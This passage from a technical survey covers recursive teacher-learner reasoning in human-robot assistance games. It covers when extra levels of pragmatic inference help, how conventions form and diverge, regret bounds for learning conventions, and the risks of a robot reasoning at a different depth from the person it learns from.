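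5. Otherwise, return the lists. When the person acts, the robot looks up the action, reads off the goal and makes the best reply to it.

With 100 goals, 100 human actions and 10 robot actions, the algorithm needs about 100,000 basic steps (the product of the three numbers), while the coordinator in the exact method would have to consider 100^100 rules. The 100,000 steps cover one state and one prior, and they exclude the work of computing the full-information values, which a standard planner has to supply for each goal.

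The shortcut example with a penalty of 0.4 also passes the test. Plain best responses got stuck there at an average payoff of 0.3, but with a slightly noisy L0 in the model, T1 walks on fine grass and L1 crosses only after seeing T1 do so. This earns 0.5, the same as the solution that Malik and colleagues' method found.

### Costly signals and shared actions

A game that fails the test may still need only one round. Suppose the penalty for harmful grass is 2 and the person loses 0.1 by walking on fine grass, because their shoes get muddy. T0 now takes the pavement whatever the reward, although a rare walk on the grass would still be evidence that the grass is fine. T1 walks on fine grass anyway, because the robot then gains 1 by taking the shortcut. The team earns 0.9 when the grass is fine and 0 when it is harmful, an average of 0.45. If the robot already knew the reward, the person could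 keep their shoes clean and the average would be 0.5. The game fails the test because signalling lowers the reward, but none of the robot's four possible plans averages more than 0.45.

The full-information value is useful even after a failure, because all further levels together could add at most the gap between it and what T1 and L1 earn. In the muddy example, that gap is 0.05. A builder can compute it from quantities the algorithm already needs, and then decide whether a better solution is worth looking for.

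Actions that several goals share are harder to deal with. Every goal needs at least one action of its own, so a game with more goals than human actions always fails the test. This would happen, for instance, with a household robot that has a hundred possible goals and a person who can make ten gestures. The failure is harmless if two goals call for the same robot behaviour from then on, because the builder can merge them and run the test again. Otherwise one action only narrows the goals down, and the robot may have to learn the rest over several steps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case to future work. Their evaluation consists of calculations on the block game, with no human participants.

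### What extra levels bought in experiments

The first extra level often helps, including with human teachers. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) describes a program that learned to write regular expressions (patterns that match text) from examples. It was trained on examples that a simulated speaker had picked to be informative to a literal listener, so it is roughly an L1. With 11 participants and 340 expressions, accuracy rose by 22.8 percentage points, from about 44% to 67%. This matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on a large set of examples written by people.

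Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, extended the idea to learners that adjust numerical parameters in small steps. At each step, the teacher sees a random batch of 20 examples and picks the one that would bring a naive learner closest to the right answer. The naive learner makes an ordinary gradient update on that example. The teacher-aware learner also asks why the teacher passed over the others, and adds a correction proportional to

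(gradient on the chosen example) − (average gradient over the batch)

The average gives more weight to examples that the learner thinks the teacher would favour. In the terms used here, these are L0, T1 and L1.

Yuan and colleagues proved that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress per step as the naive one, under two main conditions. The chosen example must also look best by the learner's own estimate, and updating on it must bring the learner closer to the truth than updating on the runner-up would. The proof has the learner assume that the teacher is very rational. As that assumed rationality grows, the correction shrinks towards zero, so the theorem rules out harm but gives little information about the size of the benefit.

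In experiments on 8 × 8 maps with a random reward in each square, the teacher-aware learner recovered the rewards much faster than the naive learner, on average over 20 runs. Yuan and colleagues then asked twenty students to teach both learners the rewards on 5 × 5 maps. At each step, a student saw the learner's current estimates and picked the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did better on every measure (p < 0.01), although it learned less from the students than from the simulated teacher. It had no advantage when the arrows were random.

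The value of better inference also depends on how much data the learner has. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. The learner had to infer the goal of each demonstration and learn how to reach it. The percentages below are averages over five runs.

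| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogic, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

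Changing both agents improved goal inference by 38 percentage points with 100 demonstrations per goal, and by 9 points with 1,000. During training, each agent earns an extra reward when it can infer its own goal from its own movements. This explains why the pragmatic learner did so much better even with a naive teacher, who was not trying to inform anyone. The experiment supports training agents to move in ways that reveal their goals. But neither agent has a model of the other, so they are not quite T1 and L1, and the experiment cannot show how much a level of recursion helps.

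Improving the lowest level can matter more than adding another. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated two players on a grid with six items. Only the signaller knew which item was the target. The signaller could walk to it, name one feature such as "red" or "circle", or give up. The players earned 8 points for reaching the target and lost 1 point for each step. In one model, based on rational speech acts, the receiver interpreted the word by language alone. In the other, called the Imagined We, the receiver also considered which player could sensibly fetch each item, so "red" probably didn't mean a red item right beside the signaller.

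Stacy and colleagues ran 500 cases for each pairing of levels, with β = 4, and counted only cases in which signalling was the best action. They also tested a wall in two positions.

| Model | Wall | Gain from the shallowest pair to the deepest | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined We | Near the receiver | 19.3% | 77.7% (shallowest pair) |
| Imagined We | Near the signaller | 25.4% | 64.0% (shallowest pair) |
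| Speech acts | Near the receiver | 20.9% | 50.0% (deepest pair) |
| Speech acts | Near the signaller | 15.6% | 44.5% (deepest pair) |

Adding levels improved both models, but the shallowest Imagined We pair outperformed the deepest speech-act pair with either wall. Anyone building a model whose L0 ignores action costs should probably fix that before computing L1.

The card game Hanabi provides a longer series of levels. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, share a limited supply of hints about colour or rank, and can score at most 25. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced agents whose first level uses only what past actions directly reveal, ignoring why they were chosen. Each higher level interprets past actions as if the level below had chosen them.

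| Level | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained agent of the same level | With an agent that imitates human players | With an agent that relies on rank hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 |

When paired with a copy of itself, the agent gained 2.5 points from the second level, 0.5 from the third and 0.2 from the fourth. With the partner that relied on rank hints, the third and fourth levels lowered the score. The hierarchy isn't identical to Lk, because each agent assumes its partner will play optimally from now on, but the shrinking gains are still relevant.

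Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared these agents with people. They calculated how often a played card should fail if hints meant only what they literally said, and subtracted how often it did fail. The difference measures how much the players read into each other's actions. In situations where both people and agents read into actions, the average distance between their profiles fell from 15.9 percentage points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 was not significantly closer than level 2. People also used some hints to point to a card other than the one the hint described. The agents did not learn to do this nearly as much at any level. The players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, which is a reason to doubt that more recursion would reproduce those conventions.

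A further level may also make a difference in only a few cases. Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, sorted the targets in a guessing game by the reasoning they require. A level-0 target has a message that fits nothing else. A level-1 target has such a message once the learner rules out all level-0 candidates, because the teacher would have identified any of those with its own unique message. In the pavement example, "fine" is level 0 and "harmful" is level 1. Level-2 targets require one more round of ruling out and appeared in only 3% of games with sets of numbers and 0.02% of games with 3D objects. A builder can run the same count on a table of rewards and demonstrations before writing any recursive code. The count may overstate the depth needed when the recursion starts from T0, because L0 already favours rewards that few demonstrations fit.

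Recent work mostly stops at two or three levels. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) limits its language-model agents to second-order reasoning, partly because studies suggest that people rarely go further. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that in Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, the benefits fall off after three levels, whether the opponent is a program or a person. Negotiators' interests partly conflict, so the same may not hold in a game with a shared payoff.

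An extra level can be worth more when it lets the robot do something new. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a robot that models what its teacher thinks the robot knows. If the teacher is wrong, the robot chooses a statement to correct the mistake, which it could not do without this model. In an earlier human study of such statements, those chosen with the teacher's possible biases in mind led to more informative teaching.

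### A stopping rule

A builder should add a level only if it changes what the robot does. With best responses, if L1 acts exactly as L0 does after every human action, the builder can safely stop, because T1 is already the best response to both and further rounds will not change either policy.

However, the policies may have stopped changing at a poor solution, so a builder should first check the two conditions for an action-separable game. In the shortcut example with a penalty of 0.4, a builder who compared only L0 with a strictly best-responding L1 would see no difference and miss the better solution.

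If the game passes, no level above L1 can improve the result, and the only remaining choice is between L0 and L1. If it fails, the gap to the full-information value limits what more computation could add. Here is the outcome for the examples so far, with L1 computed from a slightly noisy L0:

| Task | What L0 does | What L1 does | Passes the test? | Level to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, penalty 2 | Crosses only after seeing the person on the grass | The same | Yes | L0 |
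| Shortcut, penalty 0.4 | Always crosses | Crosses only after seeing the person on the grass | Yes | L1 |
| Shortcut, penalty 2, muddy grass | Crosses only after seeing the person on the grass | The same | No, the signal has a cost | L0 (at most 0.05 left to gain) |
| Blocks, b = 0.5 | Always places at the side | The same | Yes | L0 |
| Blocks, b = 0.2 | Always completes the tall shape | Always places at the side | Yes | L1 |

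The result in the last row also holds for noisier people. With β_H = 5 and β_R = 1, L1 assigns squat a probability of 71% after a side block and L2 assigns it 99%, but both place their block at the side.

With soft responses, comparing one level with the next can stop the recursion too early. Suppose the teacher values accuracy with α = 1 and the robot loses only 0.15 by crossing harmful grass. The robot then crosses whenever it puts the probability that the grass is fine above 13%. After a walk on the pavement, that probability first falls below 13% at L3. L0, L1 and L2 all cross, so comparing successive levels would stop the recursion before it reached L3, which does not cross. The builder should instead compare the current robot's actions with those at the limit, and add levels only if they differ.

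## Handling several stable outcomes

A recursion that converges gives the robot one fixed point, but the person may be at a different one. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person has a blue button and a red button and wants the robot to pick up either a blue or a red object. A person who wants the blue object should press blue if the robot matches buttons to objects of the same color, and red if it matches them to objects of the opposite color, so both conventions are fixed points.

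Suppose a correct pick is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the person is equally likely to want either object.

| Person's convention | Robot matches colours | Robot crosses colours | Robot ignores the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches colours | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crosses colours | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A pair with different conventions does worse than a pair in which the robot ignores the buttons. Neither player can detect the problem from its own calculation, because each policy is a best response to the partner that player assumes. Exact planning doesn't solve this, because the two conventions have the same value and the planner's choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties.

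Task reward can rule out some conventions, but raising the reward for being understood can make a wasteful one stable. In the guessing version of the pavement example, the crossed convention has the person walk on the grass only when doing so damages it. If a correct guess earns 1 and damaging the grass loses 2, the person won't do this, because it earns −1 while taking the pavement earns 0. If a correct guess earns 3, walking on the grass earns 1 despite the damage, and the crossed convention becomes a fixed point. It earns 2 on average, compared with 3 for the sensible convention.

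### The starting level as a focal point

People often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues expect people to do this with the buttons, where blue for blue seems more natural. They leave open how a robot should account for this.

The recursion's starting level, L0, determines which stable outcome it reaches. If L0 leans even slightly towards matching colours, a best-responding T1 always matches them. With a soft response and α above 1, the log-odds rule from earlier enlarges L0's lean at each level, unless L0 starts at exactly 50%, in which case every level stays there.

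The usual defence of this method is that both players can work out the starting level without talking to each other. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) explain in *Regularized Conventions* that standard models of language assume this about the literal meanings of words. In the pavement example, the players can work out the starting level from the reward instead. For the exponential T0, the log cross-ratio Λ equals β times the penalty for harmful grass, so it is positive whenever β and the penalty are both positive. Two players can therefore disagree about how bad the harm is, or how rational people are, and still get the same sign for Λ.

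The buttons have no such lean, because pressing either one takes the same effort and Λ is zero. The preference for matching colours comes from how people see the buttons, so the builder has to add it separately. It may differ between people and machines. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the focal points of more than 20 language models with human choices, and warns that coordination may fail if different options stand out to people and models and they can communicate little. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead gives agents a cue from the situation, namely what both are attending to.

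A builder can also avoid conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* proves that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of noise, each level has exactly one solution, so separately trained agents arrive at the same policy. But with a random starting policy, a button press means nothing at any level, as a walk did in the pavement example, so the pair picks correctly half the time. Two agents that each settled on a convention at random would also be right half the time on average, but some pairs would always succeed and others would always fail.

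### How a slight disagreement grows

Suppose the person and the robot each run the recursion privately with α = 2. The person starts from an L0 that gives the colour-matching reading 51%, and the robot starts from one that gives it 49%. The log-odds of 51% are 0.04. Seven doublings multiply this by 128 to give 5.12, or 99.4%. The robot's log-odds go from -0.04 to -5.12, so it ends up giving the same reading 0.6%.

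| Level | Person's probability of matching colours | Robot's probability of matching colours | Probability the robot gives the right object, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 21.8% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

By level 7, each player expects almost perfect communication, and the robot is almost always wrong. Starting with leans of 50.1% and 49.9% would only delay this to level 11. Strict best responses would produce opposite conventions after one round. With α = 1.17, it would take 31 levels to pass 99%. At α = 1, the leans stay at 51% and 49%, so the buttons are nearly useless but not misleading.

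A builder can check for this problem by shifting the starting table slightly in each direction and rerunning the recursion. If the meanings swap, the robot needs evidence about which convention the person uses before it relies on the result. Running the recursion for longer won't reveal the problem, because both calculations converge.

Jacob and colleagues criticise repeated-response models for being so sensitive to where they start. In their alternative, each player maximises

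payoff − λ × D(policy ‖ default)

The default is the usual meaning of each signal, D is the relative entropy used earlier, and λ sets the cost of departing from the default. With two equally likely objects, D averaged over each player's cases, and a default that gives matching colours probability τ, a fixed point with probability q satisfies

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(τ / (1 − τ)) + (2q − 1)/λ

With λ = 0.2 and a default of 90%, the only solution is q = 99.9%. With a default of 51%, there are three solutions, at q = 99.3%, near 49% and at 0.7%, so two players with opposite slight leans can still end up with opposite conventions. A λ of at least 0.5 guarantees a single solution, but at λ = 0.6 and a default of 51%, q is only 56%. The method therefore can't create a strong default, but it works well when the players already share one.

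The model of Jacob and colleagues can break some ties that rational speech acts cannot break without substantial changes. For example, "I started the car" and "I got the car to start" could each literally describe a normal or an unusual start, but only the second suggests that something unusual happened. The model derives this from the extra effort of saying the longer phrase and the rarity of the unusual event. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.960 with human judgements in four reference games, compared with 0.951 for rational speech acts, with each model at its best settings. That difference is too small to decide between them.

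### Small errors at α = 1

At α = 1 the players can't amplify a lean into opposite certainties, but small errors can still matter. The earlier T0 that steps on harmful grass 1% of the time left the learner 9% unsure at the limit. That figure follows from T0's table:

| | Grass fine | Grass harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks on pavement | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Person walks on grass | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Its cross-ratio is

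(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 99

At α = 1 every step of the recursion preserves this value. With equal priors, every row and column of the limiting table sums to one. If the learner at the limit gives "harmful" probability p after seeing pavement, the table must have p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other. So

p² / (1 − p)² = 99

p / (1 − p) = √99 ≈ 9.95

p ≈ 0.909

The table below gives the learner's belief in "harmful" after seeing pavement for several error rates.

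| T0's chance of stepping on harmful grass | L0 | L1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.666 | 0.799 | 0.969 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.792 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.726 | 0.750 |

An error of 0.01 barely affects L0 or L1, but it lowers the limit by 0.09, about forty times as much as it lowers L0. A builder who tests only the first two levels will underestimate the error's effect on a robot that uses the limit.

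These numbers are consistent with the continuity result of Wang and colleagues, which applies to square tables with at least one complete pairing, equal priors and α = 1. The result does not set a fixed ratio between an error in the table and the resulting change in the limit. In the pavement example, an error of 0.01 changes the limit by 9 times the error, and an error of 0.0001 changes it by 99 times the error.

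Some large errors have no effect, because entries outside every complete pairing don't change the limit. If T0 never steps on harmful grass, it could take the pavement 90% of the time when the grass is fine, instead of 50%, and the limit would still be certainty.

Wang and colleagues compared two errors of the same size in the earlier table of three rewards and three demonstrations, where each demonstration fits two rewards. Raising one entry from 1 to 1.5 moved the limit by 0.034, while raising a zero to 0.5 moved it by 0.155 because the new entry created another complete pairing. Builders should therefore check the zeros first, replacing each with a small number and rerunning the recursion.

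The continuity result doesn't extend to α = 2, where two tables on either side of an even split can be arbitrarily close and still lead to opposite conventions. A builder who raises α to get a clearer signal therefore has to make sure that both players start on the same side of the split.

### Learning a convention by repeated play

If the starting level doesn't settle the convention, the players can learn one from their successes and failures. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied this in July 2026 using a repeated game. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, then the assistant sees only that action and replies. Both then see their shared reward, between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins.

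They measure success by assistance regret. Over n rounds,

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is chosen in hindsight, knowing all n preferences. If regret grows more slowly than n, the average reward approaches at least 63% of that pair's average. In their general method, regret grows roughly as n^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks as n^(−1/4). Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

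A simple version of the button game shows why the two players need different learning rules. Suppose they start with opposite conventions and each switches after every failure. They will always switch together and never succeed. If the person keeps the same convention, the robot learns it after at most one mistake per button.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into a general rule that the human should change policy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. They prove that the regret is at most the sum of the regret of a planner that controls both players, the loss from the assistant catching up each time the human switches policy, and a small allowance for unusually many switches.

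The human's task is harder than the assistant's. Before each round, the human runs the planner on all earlier preferences, which produces a policy for each player, and follows the human's policy. The planner treats the assistant's policy as a list of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the assistant's reply. Under any preference, the human uses the best pair on the list, so each new pair adds less as the list grows. These diminishing returns make an efficient approximation possible. The planner also reuses the same random numbers every round, so that chance alone doesn't make it switch policies.

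The assistant only needs to know its own actions and observe the rewards. For each human action, it runs a separate learner that tries replies and can change its choice when the rewards change.

No ordinary user would run this planner, so the theorem describes what two programmed players can achieve. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, whereas a robot that learns from demonstrations usually doesn't. Even with two buttons, two objects and the bound's hidden constant set to 1, the bound is uninformative for more than 200 million rounds. That is a worst-case figure, and a patient person would teach the robot the buttons in a few presses.

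A faster version reduces regret to roughly √n, but the players must first agree on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies. The human can then signal a new policy through their actions instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. This map is itself a convention, and it is an open question whether players can achieve the same rate without one.

The 63% limit comes from computation and would remain if one program controlled both players. In the games used for the proof, the human's action is only a message. With k messages, the assistant can use at most k different replies, and each reply satisfies some set of preferences. Finding the k replies that satisfy the most preferences is the maximum coverage problem. An efficient learner that guaranteed more than 63% could solve cases of this problem that no efficient algorithm can solve unless RP = NP. In the button game,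 a program can list every policy, so the limit doesn't matter there.

The guarantee holds only if the preferences are fixed in advance. With three preferences and two messages, an opponent who chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds can limit the players to being right half the time on average, while the best fixed pair would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The guarantee may therefore not apply to a person whose wishes change in response to what the robot does.

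Learners can settle on a convention much faster by watching people who already share it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found that agents trained only with each other often chose a convention that failed with the group they later joined. When the agents also imitated that group a little during training, they were much more likely to learn a convention that worked with it in traffic, communication and team tasks.

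In the button example, the robot can learn the person's convention from very little data. Suppose it starts with a 49% probability that the person matches by colour. It sees the person press the blue button once, then learns that they wanted the blue object. If a person follows their own convention 99.4% of the time, that one example raises the probability to 99.4%. If the robot had seen the press without learning which object the person wanted, the probability would have stayed at 49%.

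The robot can also prepare for several conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) builds a pool of conventions that work badly with one another, then trains an agent that knows about the pool. With human users in the cooking game Overcooked, this agent scored higher and received better user ratings than agents trained by ordinary self-play or with a simpler measure of diversity. Sometimes the person needs to learn the robot's convention instead. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) models an assistance game in which the robot has chosen how to interpret a joystick and the user can't observe that choice.

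### Conventions that emerge from alternating training

A convention can also emerge when a program trains a teacher and a learner in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improves. Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks this way in *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*. The teacher sent one message to help the learner find a target among four or seven candidates. When the candidates were seven sets of numbers, the pair found the target 93.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the better of two earlier methods.

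High accuracy doesn't show that a person could understand the messages. In another experiment, the researchers taught the agents the literal meaning of each message, trained them together, and then tested them on objects they hadn't seen in training. With four candidates, the new method and an earlier one were almost equally accurate, at 98.6% and 97.0%. But the messages were literally true, naming an attribute the target actually had, 98.8% of the time with the new method and only 74.5% with the earlier one.

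Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the alternating updates. One agent stays fixed while the other learns, so the agent that is learning has a reason to keep the meanings that already work. This supports using a shared starting level, although it doesn't help when the starting meanings are tied. During training, the teacher also received the student's exact beliefs, which a human teacher couldn't see.

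Once a convention has formed, removing it one signal at a time may not work. Fukushima and Puphal stopped trained Hanabi agents from playing cards in situations where they relied heavily on conventions. Blocking one such situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, partly because the agents conveyed the same information elsewhere. Blocking several at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total reduction of 0.77 when each was blocked separately.

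## Testing what happens when teacher and learner reason at different depths

The calculations so far mostly paired each learner with the teacher it models, but real users won't always match the robot's model. A robot may treat each step as a lesson when the person is just walking home, or expect ordinary walking when the person is giving a lesson. Milli and Dragan proved that, in any common-payoff game, wrongly expecting a lesson is at least as bad as wrongly expecting ordinary behaviour.

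### The ranking and its proof

With U(T, L) for the expected payoff, as before, the four pairings rank as follows:

U(T1, L1) ≥ U(T1, L0) ≥ U(T0, L0) ≥ U(T0, L1)

The proof takes one line per inequality:

1. L1 is a best response to T1, so L0 cannot do better with T1 than L1 does.
2. T1 is an improving response to L0, so T1 does at least as well with L0 as T0 does.
3. L0 is a best response to T0, so L1 cannot do better with T0 than L0 does.

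L1 takes the top and bottom places and L0 takes the two in the middle, so L0's result depends less on who the person turns out to be.

The argument needs a shared payoff, a learner that maximises that same payoff given its model of the teacher, and an improving T1.

The table shows whether the ranking holds in the pavement example with α = 2. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the truth, in nats, so lower is better.

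| Teacher and learner | Average log loss | Average probability given to the truth | Correct best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, L1 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 95% |
| T1, L0 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 95% |
| T0, L0 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 75% |
| T0, L1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 75% |

The 0.65 is the mean of the losses in two cases. If the grass is fine, T0 takes the pavement half the time, and L1 then gives "fine" a probability of only 1/11, for a loss of log 11, or 2.40. The other half of the time the loss is zero, so the average is 1.20. If the grass is harmful, the loss is log(11/10), or 0.10.

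The log losses follow the ranking, but the average probabilities don't. L1 gets a higher average probability than L0 with a literal walker, because Bayes' rule is not the best response when the payoff is the average probability, and L1's overconfidence raises its score here. Comparing best guesses doesn't reveal the problem, since L0 and L1 guess the same thing after every walk. A builder who compares the two learners should therefore score them on the payoff that the robot's decisions will depend on.

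Log loss penalizes L1 for being overconfident with T0. When T0 takes the pavement, the grass is harmful two times in three, but L1 assigns this a probability of 91%. L0 is underconfident with T1, assigning 67% when the correct probability is 91%. L1's error adds 0.17 nats to the average loss, and L0's adds 0.09. L1 is therefore the better choice here only if more than 65% of demonstrators are T1.

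### A deeper learner facing a literal teacher

L0 is the best response to T0 among all learners, so extra depth can't help with a person who teaches literally, and it can do a lot of harm. The table gives the average log loss when the person is always T0 and the builder keeps adding levels to the learner.

| Learner | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
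| L2 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| L3 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.41 |
| L4 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 4.81 |
| Limit | 0.49 | No bound | No bound |

A robot that ignored the walk would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The learner does worse than that by L2 with α = 2, and by L6 with α = 1. Nearly all the loss comes from the quarter of cases in which the grass is fine but the person happens to take the pavement. The loss in those cases is log(1/ε), where ε is the probability the learner still assigns to "fine", and at α = 2 this loss roughly doubles with each level. A learner that expects T1 to always choose the best response has an infinite loss at L1.

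At α = 0.5 the mismatch does almost no harm, because ε never falls below 1/4. So the same features that make the recursion converge to a sharp signal also make it risky when teacher and learner reason at different depths.

### Limits of the ranking

Milli and Dragan note that the proof works for any neighbouring levels k and k + 1. It does not work for levels further apart, because knowing that T2 teaches L1 better than T1 does tells us nothing about how well T2 teaches L0.

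A small game shows that the order can reverse. The learner sees one of two signals and has to guess whether the reward is A, B or C, which have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Level | Teacher's signal for A | Teacher's signal for B | Teacher's signal for C | Learner's guess after signal 1 | Learner's guess after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either, 1/2 each | 1 | 2 | B | C |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A | C |
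| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | A | C |

The literal learner, L0, never guesses A, so T1 loses nothing by always sending signal 1 for A. L1 never guesses B, so T2 can send signal 2 for B without loss. Every step meets the theorem's conditions, but T2 with L0 succeeds only 30% of the time, while T0 with L2 succeeds 50% of the time. When the levels differ by two, a literal learner with a deeper teacher can therefore do worse than a literal teacher with a deeper learner.

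Language-model agents also do badly when their depths of reasoning are incompatible, although the result doesn't carry over directly to teaching. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* reports a repeated game in which two agents score only if they choose different options. Agents one order of reasoning apart scored the full 75 points, while agents of equal order or two orders apart averaged between 0 and 22. In a cooking task capped at 100 steps, pairs one order apart took 44 to 51 steps on average, and the other pairs took 84 to 100.

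That paper counts every change of player as a step, so T0, L0, T1 and L1 have orders 0, 1, 2 and 3. A teacher's and a learner's orders can therefore never be equal or two apart. T0 and L1 are three apart, a larger gap than the experiments tested. Such a pair might well succeed, because in the first game each extra order seems only to swap the choice.

The other weak point is the assumption that the teacher improves. In the earlier variant where T1 puts L0's probability itself into the exponent, L0 guesses right only 66% of the time, while L1 with a literal walker is right 75% of the time. The ranking reverses because this T1 teaches worse than someone who isn't trying to teach.

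### People teaching in a gridworld

A test with people used data from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, described earlier, which had sixty participants. Each of the three colours (orange, purple and cyan) was either safe or lost participants 2 points, which gives eight reward functions, and every participant did all eight. The "doing" group earned points for their own path. The "showing" group also earned the points a partner would go on to earn after watching that path. Excluding two participants with missing data left 464 paths.

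The showing group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. The two groups won about the same number of points, so teaching had little effect on scores in this task.

Milli and Dragan ran a literal and a pragmatic robot on these paths and counted how often each robot's most probable reward was the true one. The results had this order:

1. Literal robot, showing group
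2. Pragmatic robot, showing group
3. Literal robot, doing group
4. Pragmatic robot, doing group

The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the doing group than the literal robot did with the showing group, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

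In simulations where the teacher followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot outperformed the literal one, so the fault lies in how real teachers differ from that model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the showing group weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. When they simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

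Each simulated person could also mix the two models from step to step. An even mix fitted the showing group best as a whole, although individuals varied a lot. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when everyone used the even mix and 90% accurate when each person had their own mix. A 99-to-1 mix still predicted people far better than either pure model, probably because a pure model gives almost no probability to a few steps that people actually took, and a 1% share of the other model raises it enough.

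Mixing accounts for only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one in simulation. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot handles these better too.

Some of that robustness may have little to do with depth. The models come from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), in which Ho, Littman and colleagues chose the parameters to make simulated paths look like human ones, not to let an observer recover rewards from them. Their simulated doer has a temperature of 0.08 (temperature is the inverse of the rationality parameter), but their naive observer assumes 3.0. A step that loses 2 points is about half as likely as one that loses nothing at 3.0, but almost impossible at 0.08. An observer that expects so much noise won't draw a strong conclusion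 from one odd step, whatever its level of reasoning. Comparing the two robots over a range of temperatures would help separate the effect of depth from that of assumed noise.

The effects were milder with human observers. Ho and colleagues showed the 464 paths to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. Seeing a path from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was trying to teach multiplied them by 1.14, which would raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to about 82%. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) later reanalysed the same data and found no significant interaction between the type of path and what observers were told (p = 0.52), so mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching did not measurably harm people's judgements.

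This doesn't contradict the theorem, since people who hear that someone is teaching may not draw conclusions as strong as those the L1 formula produces. Some of the other observers, who heard nothing about the demonstrator's intentions, may also have assumed teaching anyway. The estimate is too rough to rule out a modest interaction in either direction. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the gridworld reanalysis as proof that pragmatic interpretation always backfires with real demonstrators.

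### Better prediction, worse inference

Ho and colleagues found that the pedagogic model, which adds a teaching motive, fit the showing group much better than the model without one, but did not fit the doing group significantly better. A robot can therefore model people's behavior more accurately without getting any better at inferring what they want.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For a model m of the person,

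log m(r | d) = log m(d | r) + log P(r) − log m(d)

The first term on the right measures how well the model predicts behaviour when the reward is known. The last term, which is subtracted, measures how well it predicts behaviour overall. Any accuracy that comes from patterns in people's behaviour unrelated to their reward adds to both terms and cancels.

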